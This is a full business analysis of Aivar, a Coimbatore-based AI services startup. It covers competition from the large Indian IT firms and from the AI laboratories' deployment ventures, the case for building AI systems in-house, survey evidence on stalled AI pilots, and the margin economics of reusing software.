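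That makes the figures hard to interpret. Revenue could be growing by only 1.2% because clients are ordering more work but paying less for each job, or because they are short of money. The share prices show that investors expect trouble, but not that clients have moved their work elsewhere. The large firms' combined revenue is still growing, so as a group they have not yet lost revenue to anyone.

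The slowdown is also uneven. Mid-sized Indian IT firms have outperformed the largest ones for eight years, according to *Another robust quarter for India's midcap IT firms* in The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha. The article credits their specialist knowledge, higher-value work and openness to AI. These firms may be a bigger threat to Aivar than TCS is, because they are more nimble than the largest firms and already have the foreign clients that Aivar wants.

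Meanwhile, the large firms have been buying what they lack. TCS acquired the consultancies Coastal Cloud and ListEngage, and HCL invested in Sarvam, an Indian AI laboratory. Bessemer complains that few of the large firms have published figures showing that AI has changed how they deliver or price their work. The criticism is fair, though Aivar has not published such figures either.

### The case for the AI laboratories

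In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company to do this work, within a week of each other. Both had concluded that their models could do far more than most companies were getting out of them. They argue that the people closest to the models know best what the models can do and what the next ones will do, and so can design systems that improve with each release.

OpenAI owns most of the OpenAI Deployment Company and controls it (OpenAI, 2026). The company started with more than $4 billion, about 870 times Aivar's seed round, from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect software from many suppliers), led by the private equity firm TPG. To get staff quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and specialists, whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. That deal seems to have closed, since Slaughter and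 May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on it in Britain, describes the staff as having joined. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the new company agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring its total to hundreds of engineers.

OpenAI guaranteed the investors who put up the $4 billion a minimum return of 17.5% and capped their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). These terms make the investment a bit like a loan to OpenAI. The investors needed to believe that OpenAI would keep its promise, but not that the services business would flourish, so their $4 billion shows less confidence in that business than it appears to.

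A project begins with a study of where AI would be most valuable. Engineers then work at the client company on a few chosen processes, and build, test and deploy the systems. Aivar describes its own work in almost exactly the same way.

The best example so far comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, which had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. Zhao's (赵) *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an OpenAI engineer proposed a design in which some agents check the output of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, eliminating at least half the errors. However, BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company and has reason to speak well of it. The Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients at the time and planned to favour long-standing OpenAI customers.

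Anthropic's venture is closer to Aivar's part of the market. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a firm for mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that "lack the in-house resources" to build advanced AI systems. Anthropic founded it with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), the partners named it Ode with Anthropic in July and chose the founders of Fractional AI, a small consultancy the venture had bought in May, to run it.

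Ode launched with $1.5 billion in backing and about 100 engineers, as TNW's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* reported. More than half of the engineers had founded startups. The engineering team had grown to roughly 160 by late August, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter relaying another Wall Street Journal report. That month Ode bought Casper Studios, a consultancy that connects Claude to clients' existing systems, according to Millward (2026) in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*.

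| | Aivar | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside money** | $4.6 million | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Staff** | More than 100 in January 2026; a later advert claims 150 | Hundreds of engineers, including Northslope | About 160 engineers in August 2026 |
| **Typical client** | Companies of no stated size | Organisations with complex problems, often existing OpenAI customers | Mid-sized companies |
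| **AI models** | Several companies' models, through AWS | OpenAI's | Anthropic's where possible, otherwise rivals' |

The difference in staff is far smaller than the difference in money, and a few hundred engineers cannot serve every company that wants an AI agent. Good engineers are scarce, and in November the labs and their partners were still working out how to hire enough of them and how to charge clients, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

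Ode's prices may also leave room for cheaper competitors. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, describes a project for LogicGate, which sells risk management software. For a fixed fee of a few million dollars, Ode built an agent that cut the setup time for new LogicGate customers from 120 days to 90 or fewer. That fee is about the size of Aivar's entire seed round. Many mid-sized companies would want something cheaper, and a firm paying Indian salaries could offer it.

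But most of Ode's several dozen clients pay a fixed fee and own the resulting software outright. They can sell it without paying Ode a royalty, as LogicGate is doing. Aivar would find it hard to match those terms while reusing its accelerators for all its clients. Fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay bonuses tied to results, though Ode wants more of them to. So even with $1.5 billion and its pick of engineers, Ode has mostly not managed to sell outcomes, which Bessemer expects AI-native firms to do.

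An independent firm can also let clients choose any model, while the laboratories would rather sell their own. This is probably a modest advantage. Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technology officer, told TNW that most of the effort doesn't go into choosing the model, and Kousik Rajendran similarly estimates that the model is about 20% of the work. Aivar also has a similar bias towards AWS.

Bessemer thinks the laboratories made their move because they found the large IT services firms lacking in AI skill and decided to bypass them. Anthropic says instead that large integrators lead this work for the biggest companies, that it will keep investing in those partnerships, and that the new firm adds capacity for smaller clients. Anthropic is unlikely to criticize its partners in public, so its account deserves some suspicion too. But Capgemini, one of the large IT services firms, has invested in OpenAI's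 company, and Infosys is a partner of Anthropic, which would be odd if the laboratories were trying to bypass such firms.

The laboratories could buy Aivar as well as compete with it. Fractional AI started in 2024, the same year as Aivar, and Ode bought it two years later. Between May and August 2026, the two ventures bought or agreed to buy four small AI services firms: Fractional AI, Tomoro, Northslope and Casper Studios. Aivar's investors, Sorin and Bessemer, could therefore make money even if the laboratories come to dominate the market. Whether they would make much is unclear, since Ode did not disclose what it paid for Fractional AI.

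### The case for building in-house

Bessemer also gives a good account of the case for using no outside firm, though it has a strong incentive to play that case down. It says that AI coding tools now let a small internal team do much of the work that once took a large offshore team, and that this shifts spending from both IT services firms and AI-native services firms to the tools and computing that the internal team uses.

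Its two examples are Stripe and Klarna. Stripe, a payments company, trained its own AI model on tens of billions of transactions. The share of card-testing fraud (criminals trying out stolen card numbers) that it detected at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Bessemer says a company would once have bought such a system from an outside supplier. Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, built a customer service assistant that does the work of about 700 employees.

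Neither company is typical. Both employ many good programmers, and Stripe had data that no consultancy could have supplied. Few mid-sized manufacturers have the programmers or data to train a payments model like Stripe's.

They would not need to, however. For the invoice agent, the models are available through Bedrock, AWS publishes a design for the matching process, and a coding agent can write most of the connections to the accounting system. Two programmers who already know that system might manage the rest. They would also know about the trucking company that always invoices in the wrong currency, or could ask a colleague who does. When the rules change, they can update the agent that afternoon without a contract, and the company avoids any argument about who owns the accelerator.

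Coding agents also keep improving, so two programmers can handle a growing range of jobs. An outside firm gets faster with the same tools, but the benefit is limited because the client still has to choose a supplier, negotiate a contract and explain the business. If a project shrinks from six months to three weeks, those steps can become a large part of the total time.

But writing the code is only part of the job. Somebody also has to decide which process to change, persuade the department to change it, test the agent on awkward cases, and fix it two years later when the programmers have left. A company doing this for the first time will make mistakes that an experienced firm has already made with earlier clients. BBVA has plenty of engineers, but its team was stuck until an outsider suggested a better design.

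The BBVA case supports both sides. The bank needed help, but only from one engineer, whose idea of having agents check other agents is easy to reuse once someone has explained it. If this is the usual pattern, companies will buy a little expert advice early on and then do more and more themselves. Aivar could sell such a company its assessment, but not a long series of projects or years of managed services.

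### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether most companies need outside help, and for how long. Everyone selling services says most companies need it, and usually cites the many AI pilots that never reach production. Those who favor in-house work accept that companies struggle at first, but blame inexperience, which they expect better tools and practice to cure. A large bank with old systems and a software company with 50 programmers could easily reach different answers.

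Another question is whether reusing software leads to lasting profit. Bessemer thinks each project makes the next one cheaper for a firm like Aivar. But if coding agents make software cheap for everyone, a library of reusable parts is worth less, because a rival can write its own in a few weeks. Ode lets its clients own and resell what it builds, which suggests it does not expect to earn much from owning the code. Anthropic can afford that more easily than Aivar, because it also earns money whenever the finished system uses Claude.

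The views also differ on whether a small firm can win clients abroad. The large IT services firms have decades of relationships, and the investors and consultancies behind OpenAI's company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses that could become customers. Aivar has a connection with AWS and pays the low Indian wages that the large firms built their business on. It may well be cheaper than Ode for an American manufacturer, but it still has to make itself known to such clients.

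## Do stalled AI projects show a need for outside firms?

Aivar's founders built the company around the problem of stalled AI pilots. Kousik Rajendran thinks that companies already have good enough models and money to spend, and that their projects fail when they have to work with the rest of the business. He told Koteyan that he saw this dozens of times at AWS. A customer would build an impressive prototype, spend eighteen months on integration, messy data and compliance reviews, and usually let the project lapse.

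Rajendran names three obstacles: old systems, compliance requirements, and the need for people to trust the output. For the invoice agent, overcoming them would mean the dull work of handling contracts that arrive in a dozen formats, preparing a way to undo a bad update, and persuading the invoice checkers to rely on the agent. Rajendran has some experience of this, because before AWS he co-founded a healthcare software company, where an outage could affect patients' care.

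The account is plausible, but it is also a sales pitch. And an AWS architect tends to meet the customers who need help, so he probably saw more than his share of struggling projects. Getting from stalled pilots to a reason to hire Aivar also takes several steps:

1. Many AI pilots stall.
2. They stall mainly for want of skilled execution.
3. Outside firms supply that skill better than a company's own staff.
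4. A small specialist supplies it better than a large firm.

The evidence gets thinner towards the bottom of the list.

### The "95%" figure

Koteyan writes that 70% to 90% of AI projects never get past the pilot stage, referring only loosely to industry surveys. The best-known figure is higher. In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, a Fortune article, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week, and Kahn (2025) listed the figure among the reasons in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

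*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a report by NANDA, a project with roots at MIT that develops technical standards for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI systems for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use.

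Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the "95%" includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. The percentages seem to come from the 52 interviews, in which case about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. If three of the 52 succeeded, the usual margin of error puts the overall success rate between about 1% and 16%.

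The researchers also set a high bar for success, counting a system only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere, the report defines success as use beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and its summary makes a third claim, that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who noticed that a project could miss the bar and still earn a return. Werbach wanted NANDA to publish its data or retract the report.

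NANDA also had something to gain, since the report recommends agents that remember and learn, and names NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. Kahn saw no sign that the researchers had skewed their results, but the report is still a poor source for a failure rate. Romero (2025) noted in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* that a Wharton report ten weeks later put the share of companies already seeing positive returns from generative AI at 75%.

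### How many pilots reach production

Newer surveys are larger, but their sponsors also have a commercial interest in AI. Three come from venture capital firms that invest in AI startups: Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), Wing VC's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and Mayfield's *The Agentic Enterprise in 2026* (2026). Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) comes from a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, and Jitterbit's survey (2026) comes from a company that sells automation software.

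| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Madrona | 150 senior decision-makers | 83% had moved fewer than half of the past year's pilots into production |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | 25% had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production |
| Wing VC | 181 chief-level officers, October 2025 | The median respondent expected half of pilots to reach production |
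| Mayfield | 266 technology chiefs | 42% had AI agents in production |
| Jitterbit | Companies that had begun using AI | 2.5% reported failure or a negative return |

These results measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A company with one agent in production and nine abandoned pilots would count as a success by Mayfield's measure and a poor performer by Madrona's.

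Such figures can also be misreported. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presented Deloitte's figure as a share of pilots, when it was a share of companies. Deloitte's figure fits an average success rate anywhere from 10% to 55%.

Many AI pilots stall, probably more than half at most large companies. But a pilot is a trial, and a company that never abandons one is probably trying too few ideas. One chief information officer told Wing VC that their company was running 1,000 experiments and would be happy if 10% worked. Another expected 75% to succeed because their company chose its pilots carefully. We can't infer much from the lower rate about whether the first company needs a consultant.

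*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of American businesses by the US Census Bureau, which sells neither AI nor investments. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. Around 18% used AI. Most of these users had it in three business functions or fewer, and rarely in production, distribution or sourcing, where the invented manufacturer would want it.

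The Census results cover AI use, not pilots, but they allow an indirect check. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for early 2025. If most AI plans had been abandoned, use should have fallen well short of expectations. This is only weak evidence against the founders' claim, however, because "using AI" can mean drafting emails with a chatbot, which needs no integration.

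### Why pilots stall

Buyers' explanations mostly support Rajendran. Madrona's respondents ranked integration as the main reason pilots fail to reach production, followed by security and compliance, then doubts about the financial return. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. In Wing VC's survey, half of the large companies named integration as their most important challenge, and 49% named data. Deloitte warns that integration problems can stretch a three-month job to 18 months, the same length of time that Rajendran's AWS customers struggled.

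But some projects stall for reasons other than a lack of skill. If the manufacturer's finance director works out that the invoice agent would cost more than it saves, cancelling it is the right decision, and a better engineer might not change that result. An outside firm can prepare the documents for a security review, but the client's staff have to approve them. Madrona's respondents also put user enthusiasm slightly ahead of executive backing and smooth integration as a reason to expand a pilot.

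Some AI projects stall because the company picked the wrong task. When Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among uses of AI, the executives gave at least half to sales and marketing, although some of the largest savings the researchers documented were in back-office work. This explanation supports the case for Aivar fairly well, because its assessment is supposed to help clients choose tasks. The successful categories in the NANDA report also included document automation and voice AI for routing calls, which are close to what Velogent and Convogent do.

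Weak models probably explain some of the early failures too. The NANDA interviews covered pilots launched since January 2024, and users ranked poor model output as the second most common barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. They complained of systems that forgot context and repeated mistakes. Rajendran says that model performance "was never the hard part", but it was evidently a problem for these users. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of those pilots might succeed today even if the same teams built them.

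AI projects sometimes stall because nobody is in charge. Anand S leads innovation at Straive, a services firm with thousands of staff in India. His *Where Enterprise AI is headed* (2026), which an AI system wrote from transcripts of his calls and he then corrected, describes some of the firm's projects. At one media client, Straive produced many proposals and good demonstrations but deployed nothing, because the project had no delivery owner. At an investment firm, the team argued about which agent software to use before agreeing on how to test the result. Straive is an outside firm, so hiring one evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody takes charge.

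A less gloomy explanation is that changing a business takes time. *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies*, published by the American think tank AEI, describes how slowly AT&T replaced its switchboard operators with machines. The operators' work affected nearly everything else the company did, so it had to reorganise around the machines first, and even then automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Similarly, the manufacturer might have to standardise its freight contracts before it can use the invoice agent. Aivar could advise on that, but it would struggle to do it in a twelve-week project.

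### Outside firms against in-house teams

In the most quoted comparison, from the NANDA report, systems from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for systems that companies built themselves. Kahn overstated the gap by writing that in-house projects worked a third as often, when the ratio in the report is about half.

The comparison is weak even without that mistake. It sets partnerships involving "learning-capable, customized tools" against in-house systems of every quality, which favors the partnerships. The researchers also warn that companies choosing partners may differ in skill and appetite for risk, and that the difference in outcomes does not prove that partnerships cause success.

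It is unclear what the percentages measure. The text describes them as success rates, but a table headed "% of Deployments" gives 66% and 33%, which add up to almost 100%, as shares of a total would. If they are shares, two-thirds of the successful systems came from partnerships. That would favour outside firms more strongly, because in-house attempts were more common, but the number of successes could be tiny. The percentages also cannot be success rates on the measure behind the "95%" figure, because only a quarter of the organisations with pilots succeeded on that measure, and any average of 33% and 67% would be at least 33%.

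Buying a tool is also different from hiring Aivar, which builds a system for the client to own. The report has a separate category for internal teams that develop a system with an outside vendor. This category sounds closer to many of Aivar's projects, but the researchers had too little data to give a figure for it.

McKinsey's *Reimagining the value proposition of tech services for agentic AI* offers better evidence that companies need outside firms. McKinsey surveyed 200 executives and lists a shortage of internal expertise among the three main obstacles to wider use of agents, alongside integration and security. A company without the right engineers has to hire them, train its staff or use an outside firm, and using an outside firm is usually quickest. Yet McKinsey also expects the existing business of technology services firms to shrink by 20% to 30%, partly because very large companies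 will do more of this work in-house. McKinsey sells advice to technology services firms, so it has a reason to make the change sound urgent.

Outside firms also face problems that employees don't. A group of schools would not let Straive take away its data, about 400,000 rows, so Straive had to redesign the project to send queries in and get summaries back. The schools' own analysts could have worked on the data directly. Aivar avoids part of this problem by building inside the client's AWS account, but it still needs the client's permission to see the data.

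A proper test would compare similar projects at similar companies with and without outside help, but none of these surveys does that. The case for outside firms therefore rests mostly on common sense, which is fairly convincing for a manufacturer with two programmers but much less so for a bank with 5,000.

### Small firms against large ones

Many buyers interviewed for the NANDA report distrusted startups. The head of procurement at a global consumer goods company preferred to wait for an existing outsourcing partner to add AI, because that partner already knew the company's policies and processes. The report advises startups to sell through familiar marketplaces and referrals, which is roughly what Aivar does through AWS.

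Aivar may be better suited to smaller clients. The best mid-sized companies in the report took about 90 days to go from pilot to full use, while companies with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer. Aivar promises six to twelve weeks, which looks achievable at a mid-sized client but rather optimistic at a large one. Rajendran himself advises buyers to be sceptical of anyone promising quick results.

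Madrona found that 77% of companies review their AI suppliers at least every six months. Such frequent reviews give a newcomer like Aivar regular chances to replace other suppliers, but also regularly expose it to being replaced by its own clients.

None of this shows whether small suppliers get more pilots into production than large ones. Aivar could provide some evidence by publishing the share of its pilots still in everyday use a year later, but it has published its number of customers instead.

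### Whether better models reduce the need

Coding agents speed up only part of a project. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the work on the invoice agent, and that coding agents cut that by 90%. The total work then falls by 36%, and code makes up about 6% of what is left. The manufacturer's own employees are well placed to do much of the rest, so the manufacturer has less reason to hire outside engineers.

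In McKinsey's annual survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, August 2026). The question was about software, not consultants, but the same reasoning applies to hiring a firm to build a simple document agent.

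Other results from the survey suggest the opposite. The share of organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Both groups could use the same improved models, so the smaller organisations must have lacked something else. Skilled staff is an obvious candidate, though, like AT&T's smaller exchanges, they may also have fewer tasks big enough to be worth automating. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was also about the same as the year before, at 37%, which fits Rajendran's claim that better models are not enough.

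The need for outside help will probably shrink fastest at large companies with plenty of programmers, and last longest at mid-sized ones with few. Those mid-sized companies are Aivar's best prospects, but Anthropic's venture, Ode, was set up to serve the same companies.

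## Does reusing software make each new project more profitable?

Even if many mid-sized companies hire outside firms, Aivar could become a decent consultancy without becoming a great investment. A consultancy usually needs about twice as many people to do twice as much work. A software company can sell another copy at almost no extra cost, so investors pay much more for each dollar of its revenue. Bessemer thinks AI-native services firms can earn margins like a software company's, and it cites Aivar as an example of how.

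The argument is that each project produces reusable components, such as code that reads invoices or connects to an accounting system, so the next project takes engineers fewer hours. If the price falls by less than the cost, the gross margin rises, and it should keep rising as the firm collects more components.

### Bessemer's five levers

Reuse is one of five "levers" that Bessemer Venture Partners says can raise a services firm's margin. The last column compares each one with what is publicly known about Aivar.

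| Lever | Bessemer's example | Aivar |
|---|---|---|
| Do the whole job, not one step | Graph AI handles reports of drug side effects from intake to submission | Usually builds a system that the client can run |
| Learn from every exception | Wonderful's customer-service agents learn from the cases that people had to resolve | Possible, but the data is in the client's AWS account |
| Make each result cheaper to produce | A busy agent business sends easy requests to small models and stores repeated work | Convogent can choose between models, but clients apparently pay the bill |
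| Reuse earlier work | Aivar's accelerators | The lever that fits it best |
| Use a small, skilled team | Tessera modernises companies' core business systems with far fewer consultants | More than 100 staff, of unknown seniority |

Bessemer says Aivar's accelerators began as work for individual clients, which the company then "distilled into reusable IP". This is mildly encouraging, because a client once needed each component enough to pay for it. As a shareholder, Bessemer can probably see what Aivar's projects cost, but it gives no figures. Its statement that the cost of serving a new customer falls "with every customer added" is too strong. Once Aivar has a good invoice reader, working for a tenth invoicing client will improve it little, and a client with an unfamiliar problem may cost more to serve than the previous one.

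### A worked example

The project lengths in this example, in weeks, are the midpoints of the deployment times that Aivar gave for its logistics client's first and later systems. The other figures are invented. A team costs 10 a week, and the firm charges 100 for the first project.

| | First project | Later, same price | Later, price cut to 40 | Later, billed by the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weeks** | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
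| **Price** | 100 | 100 | 40 | 35.7 |
| **Cost** | 70 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Gross profit** | 30 | 75 | 15 | 10.7 |
| **Gross margin** | 30% | 75% | 37.5% | 30% |

If the price holds, the gross margin rises from 30% to 75%, and the firm starts to look like a software company. If competition cuts the price to 40, the margin still rises to 37.5%, but the gross profit on each project halves, so the firm needs twice as many projects to earn the same total gross profit.

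Twice as many projects may not be enough, because engineers are also paid between projects. Over seven weeks the team costs 70, and two projects at 40 bring in 80, which leaves 10. To make 30 again, the firm needs two and a half projects. The team can finish at most 2.8, so there isn't much room for a client who signs two weeks late.

Gross margin also excludes the cost of finding clients. If winning each contract costs 10, the original project leaves 20 and the cheaper one leaves 5. The firm would have to sell four cheaper projects to match one original project, and those four would take the team ten weeks.

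The accelerator saves 45 on each project, but the firm's profit rises only if it keeps some of that saving. If the price falls to 55, the client gets the whole saving and the firm still makes 30, the same as before. If the price falls to 40, the firm makes 15, half its original profit.

### Who keeps the saving?

A firm that bills by the week at its old rate gets about 36 for the shorter project, and its margin stays at 30%. It needs something like a fixed price to keep the saving, and Aivar has not said whether it charges one.

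Fractal Analytics, an Indian AI services company with more than 6,000 staff, provides some of the best public evidence. It listed its shares in February 2026. (It is not Fractional AI, the small consultancy that Ode bought.) In the quarter to June 2026, 58% of its pricing was still based on inputs, chiefly staff time, according to Fractal (2026). The other 42% was based on agreed outputs, business results or software licences, and the company wants to raise that share to 60%.

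Fractal's chief financial officer told analysts in March that output-based projects earn more because the company manages them from start to finish and can use its own productivity tools. Fractal said the move towards such contracts, along with price rises and better productivity, added 1.15 percentage points to its gross margin in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Pay rises and currency movements offset most of that gain. The pricing method therefore seems to affect profit as Bessemer expects, but a gain of about one point is far smaller than the jump to 75% in the example.

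Reuse also depends on how alike the clients are, so Aivar would find it easier if it stuck to one industry. Even then, two manufacturers may run the same accounting software but store their freight rates differently, one in a database and the other in a folder of scanned letters. Suppose two of the original seven weeks went on getting access to the client's systems, learning its payment rules and testing awkward cases. Reusing components would not shorten that work. A firm that had cut the project to two and a half weeks would already have removed 90% of the work it could remove, so reuse would save little more time on later projects.

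Model and computing bills probably have little effect on Aivar's margin at present, because clients appear to pay them directly. Fractal has the same arrangement for Cogentiq, its platform for AI agents. Under this arrangement, the client gets the saving when the firm finds a cheaper way to run an agent. A firm that charged a fixed fee per checked invoice would keep that saving, but it would also have to cover any increase in the bill. Srikanth Velamakanni, Fractal's chief executive, said in July that the cost of using models was "currently going out of hand", though he expected it to fall within a few quarters. Bessemer Venture Partners expects the best firms to protect their margins by giving routine work to cheap models that anyone can download, but says few have planned for this.

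Competition is probably the biggest threat to the price. BNP Paribas India reviewed the latest results of 15 Indian IT services firms and found that clients were pushing prices down by demanding a share of the productivity gains from AI, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Even so, 53% of the firms beat analysts' expectations for operating margin, although expectations were low and 40% missed them.

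Forrester's *Four Forces Shape The Future Of Technology Services* tells buyers to ask for lower costs and faster delivery on complex projects. It also says that services firms in general are investing in reusable software and ready-made solutions. If Aivar's rivals are all doing the same, reuse gives Aivar an advantage only while it reuses software better than they do, and otherwise it needs its accelerators just to keep up.

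Lower prices would do less harm if they led clients to order far more work. Velamakanni thinks they will. He says a project that once took a year might take a month, but there could be 1,000 projects where there used to be ten. Fractal's revenue does not show this yet. Excluding currency effects, it grew by 9% in the year to the June 2026 quarter and 10% in the year to the September quarter, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026). Its average over the previous decade was about 30% a year. A sharp fall in work for technology, media and telecoms clients explains much of the slowdown in the June quarter, so these figures are not strong evidence against his prediction.

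The client's own programmers limit the price too. If they could build the invoice agent for 50, Aivar could not charge much more than that, however little its own work cost, though it could add something for being less likely to fail. Some work may also disappear. Velamakanni expects demand for dashboards and one-off data analysis to fall to zero soon, which would make a firm's reusable components for those jobs worthless.

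### What similar companies earn

Companies count direct costs differently, so their gross margins are only roughly comparable. Fractal reported a gross margin of 48.2% for the quarter to March 2026. It was 45.7% in the following quarter. On the March call, a Goldman Sachs analyst called a margin of about 47% "significantly higher" than those of India's listed services companies. Those companies also use Indian engineers to connect clients' systems, much like Aivar, but on a far larger scale and with more of the old hourly billing.

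Fractal is a closer match to Aivar because it sells AI projects from India and has a reusable platform, although it is 26 years old and seeks clients such as companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Its margin suggests that an AI specialist can be more profitable than an ordinary IT services firm. Reuse may contribute, but specialist skills and rich clients could explain the margin just as well.

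The recent change in Fractal's margin also had more to do with the rupee and staff costs than with software. In the June quarter, the margin rose by 0.29 points from a year earlier. A weaker rupee added 2.73 points, since Fractal earns much of its money abroad and pays many of its staff in India. Pay rises reduced the margin by 0.75 points, and hiring for future growth reduced it by 1.69. Without the weaker rupee, the margin would have fallen by more than two points. Aivar would benefit in the same way if it won American clients, but would lose that benefit if the rupee recovered.

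A high gross margin doesn't guarantee much profit either. Fractal's net income in that quarter was about 8% of revenue, because it spent 24% on selling and administration and also had to pay for research and development. Its total research and development spending, including the part it did not charge against that quarter's profit, was almost 7% of revenue. The segment that contains its Asper software and its training business had a gross margin of 65% and still lost ₹14 crore. The worked example leaves out the cost of building and updating the accelerator.

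Palantir is Bessemer's main example of a high-margin business with many engineers on site, and Bessemer's figure of more than 80% for Palantir's margin is sound. Palantir reported a margin of 84% for the third quarter of 2025, excluding share-based pay, according to Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Rounded figures for early 2026 from OpenCapital (2026) also imply a margin above 80%.

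But Palantir is a poor guide to Aivar because it is so much larger. Its quarterly revenue almost doubled in a year, to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026). Its 20 largest customers paid it an average of $146 million each over twelve months (Palantir, 2026), about 32 times Aivar's whole seed round.

How Palantir charges matters even more than its size. One client, a home appliance maker, bought a $1 million pilot, then signed a $3 million-a-year contract and later expanded it to $15 million a year. Palantir can do the hard initial work cheaply because clients keep paying for the platform afterwards. Aivar's clients own the systems it builds and may need only maintenance, so Aivar has much less opportunity to earn money later.

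### Can custom work become a product?

An older objection from sceptics is that custom work rarely turns into a product. An engineer at a client's office has to finish that client's system by the deadline. A general version takes longer because it must handle situations that this client doesn't have, and the client has no reason to pay for the extra time. Later clients then want their own exceptions. After a few years the firm may have 20 slightly different invoice readers to maintain instead of one product.

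Bessemer accepts much of the history behind this objection. It says cloud-era companies such as LegalZoom in legal services, Lemonade in insurance and Compass in property improved the customer's experience without changing the economics of the underlying work. Fractal's figures also support the objection. Its products brought in only 4% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter, though their annual sales rate had grown by 39% in a year. The share is small partly because Fractal's product deals are much smaller than its services contracts.

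The best reply is that AI can now do much of the non-standard work that earlier software couldn't handle. An agent can operate an old accounting system through its screens, so engineers may not have to build a special connection for every client. According to Bessemer, success rates on tests of this skill have risen from about 12% to within a few points of human performance. Coding agents can also adapt a component to a new client quickly, so 20 versions of the invoice reader are less of a burden than before.

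Bessemer adds that a services firm can learn from its own work. Strala, which handles insurance claims, records every correction its claims staff make and adjusts its system until that type of mistake stops. The argument is convincing for Strala, which does similar work continually. Aivar builds different systems for different industries, and the manufacturer's invoice checkers would make most of their corrections after Aivar's engineers had left. Aivar would need a managed services contract to see those corrections and the client's permission to use them elsewhere. Its rivals can also buy the same coding agents.

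These objections don't apply to a more modest version of the reuse argument, because it doesn't require a product. If accelerators save a third of the labour on the hypothetical project, and the firm and the client split the saving equally, the cost falls from 70 to about 47 and the price from 100 to about 88. The gross margin rises from 30% to 47%, about the same as Fractal's. Aivar would then be a very good consultancy, but it would still have to hire people to grow.

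## What the money can buy and the plan to expand abroad

Aivar has to hire people to grow, so most of the $4.6 million will go to salaries. That can pay many employees in Coimbatore but very few in the United States. Besides the uses it announced in January, Aivar plans to build sales teams. It wants more than 200 employees and 200 customers, with a larger share of customers from abroad. About 80% of its customers are now Indian.

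On the January figures, that share means about 64 customers in India and 16 abroad. If Aivar grew to 200 customers, half of them abroad, it would need to add about 36 in India and 84 abroad. Most of the growth would have to come from places where few people have heard of it.

### How far $4.6 million goes

Two job adverts on Cutshort's *Aivar Innovations Pvt Ltd* page offer engineers in Coimbatore ₹12 lakh to ₹25 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000). The midpoint is ₹18.5 lakh, or about $20,600. At that salary, the ₹41.3 crore (4,130 lakh) round would pay for about 223 years of an engineer's work, or 100 extra engineers for a little over two years.

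The real number is lower, because this calculation leaves out benefits, offices and recruitment, and senior people cost more. If these add 30% to the cost, the money covers about 172 years of work. But new engineers earn fees, and one who works on client projects for most of the year should cover her own cost. Cutshort's profile also lists Aivar's stage as "Profitable". If that is accurate, the existing business doesn't need the investors' money. Aivar can probably afford to reach 200 staff if it hires mainly in India.

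The same money runs out sooner in the US. At an assumed $200,000 a year per employee, including benefits and other costs, it covers 23 years of one employee's work. The table shows what happens if Aivar spends the whole round over two years and splits it between the two countries.

| Staff in the US | Staff that the rest of the money pays for in Coimbatore |
|---|---|
| None | 111 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 14 |

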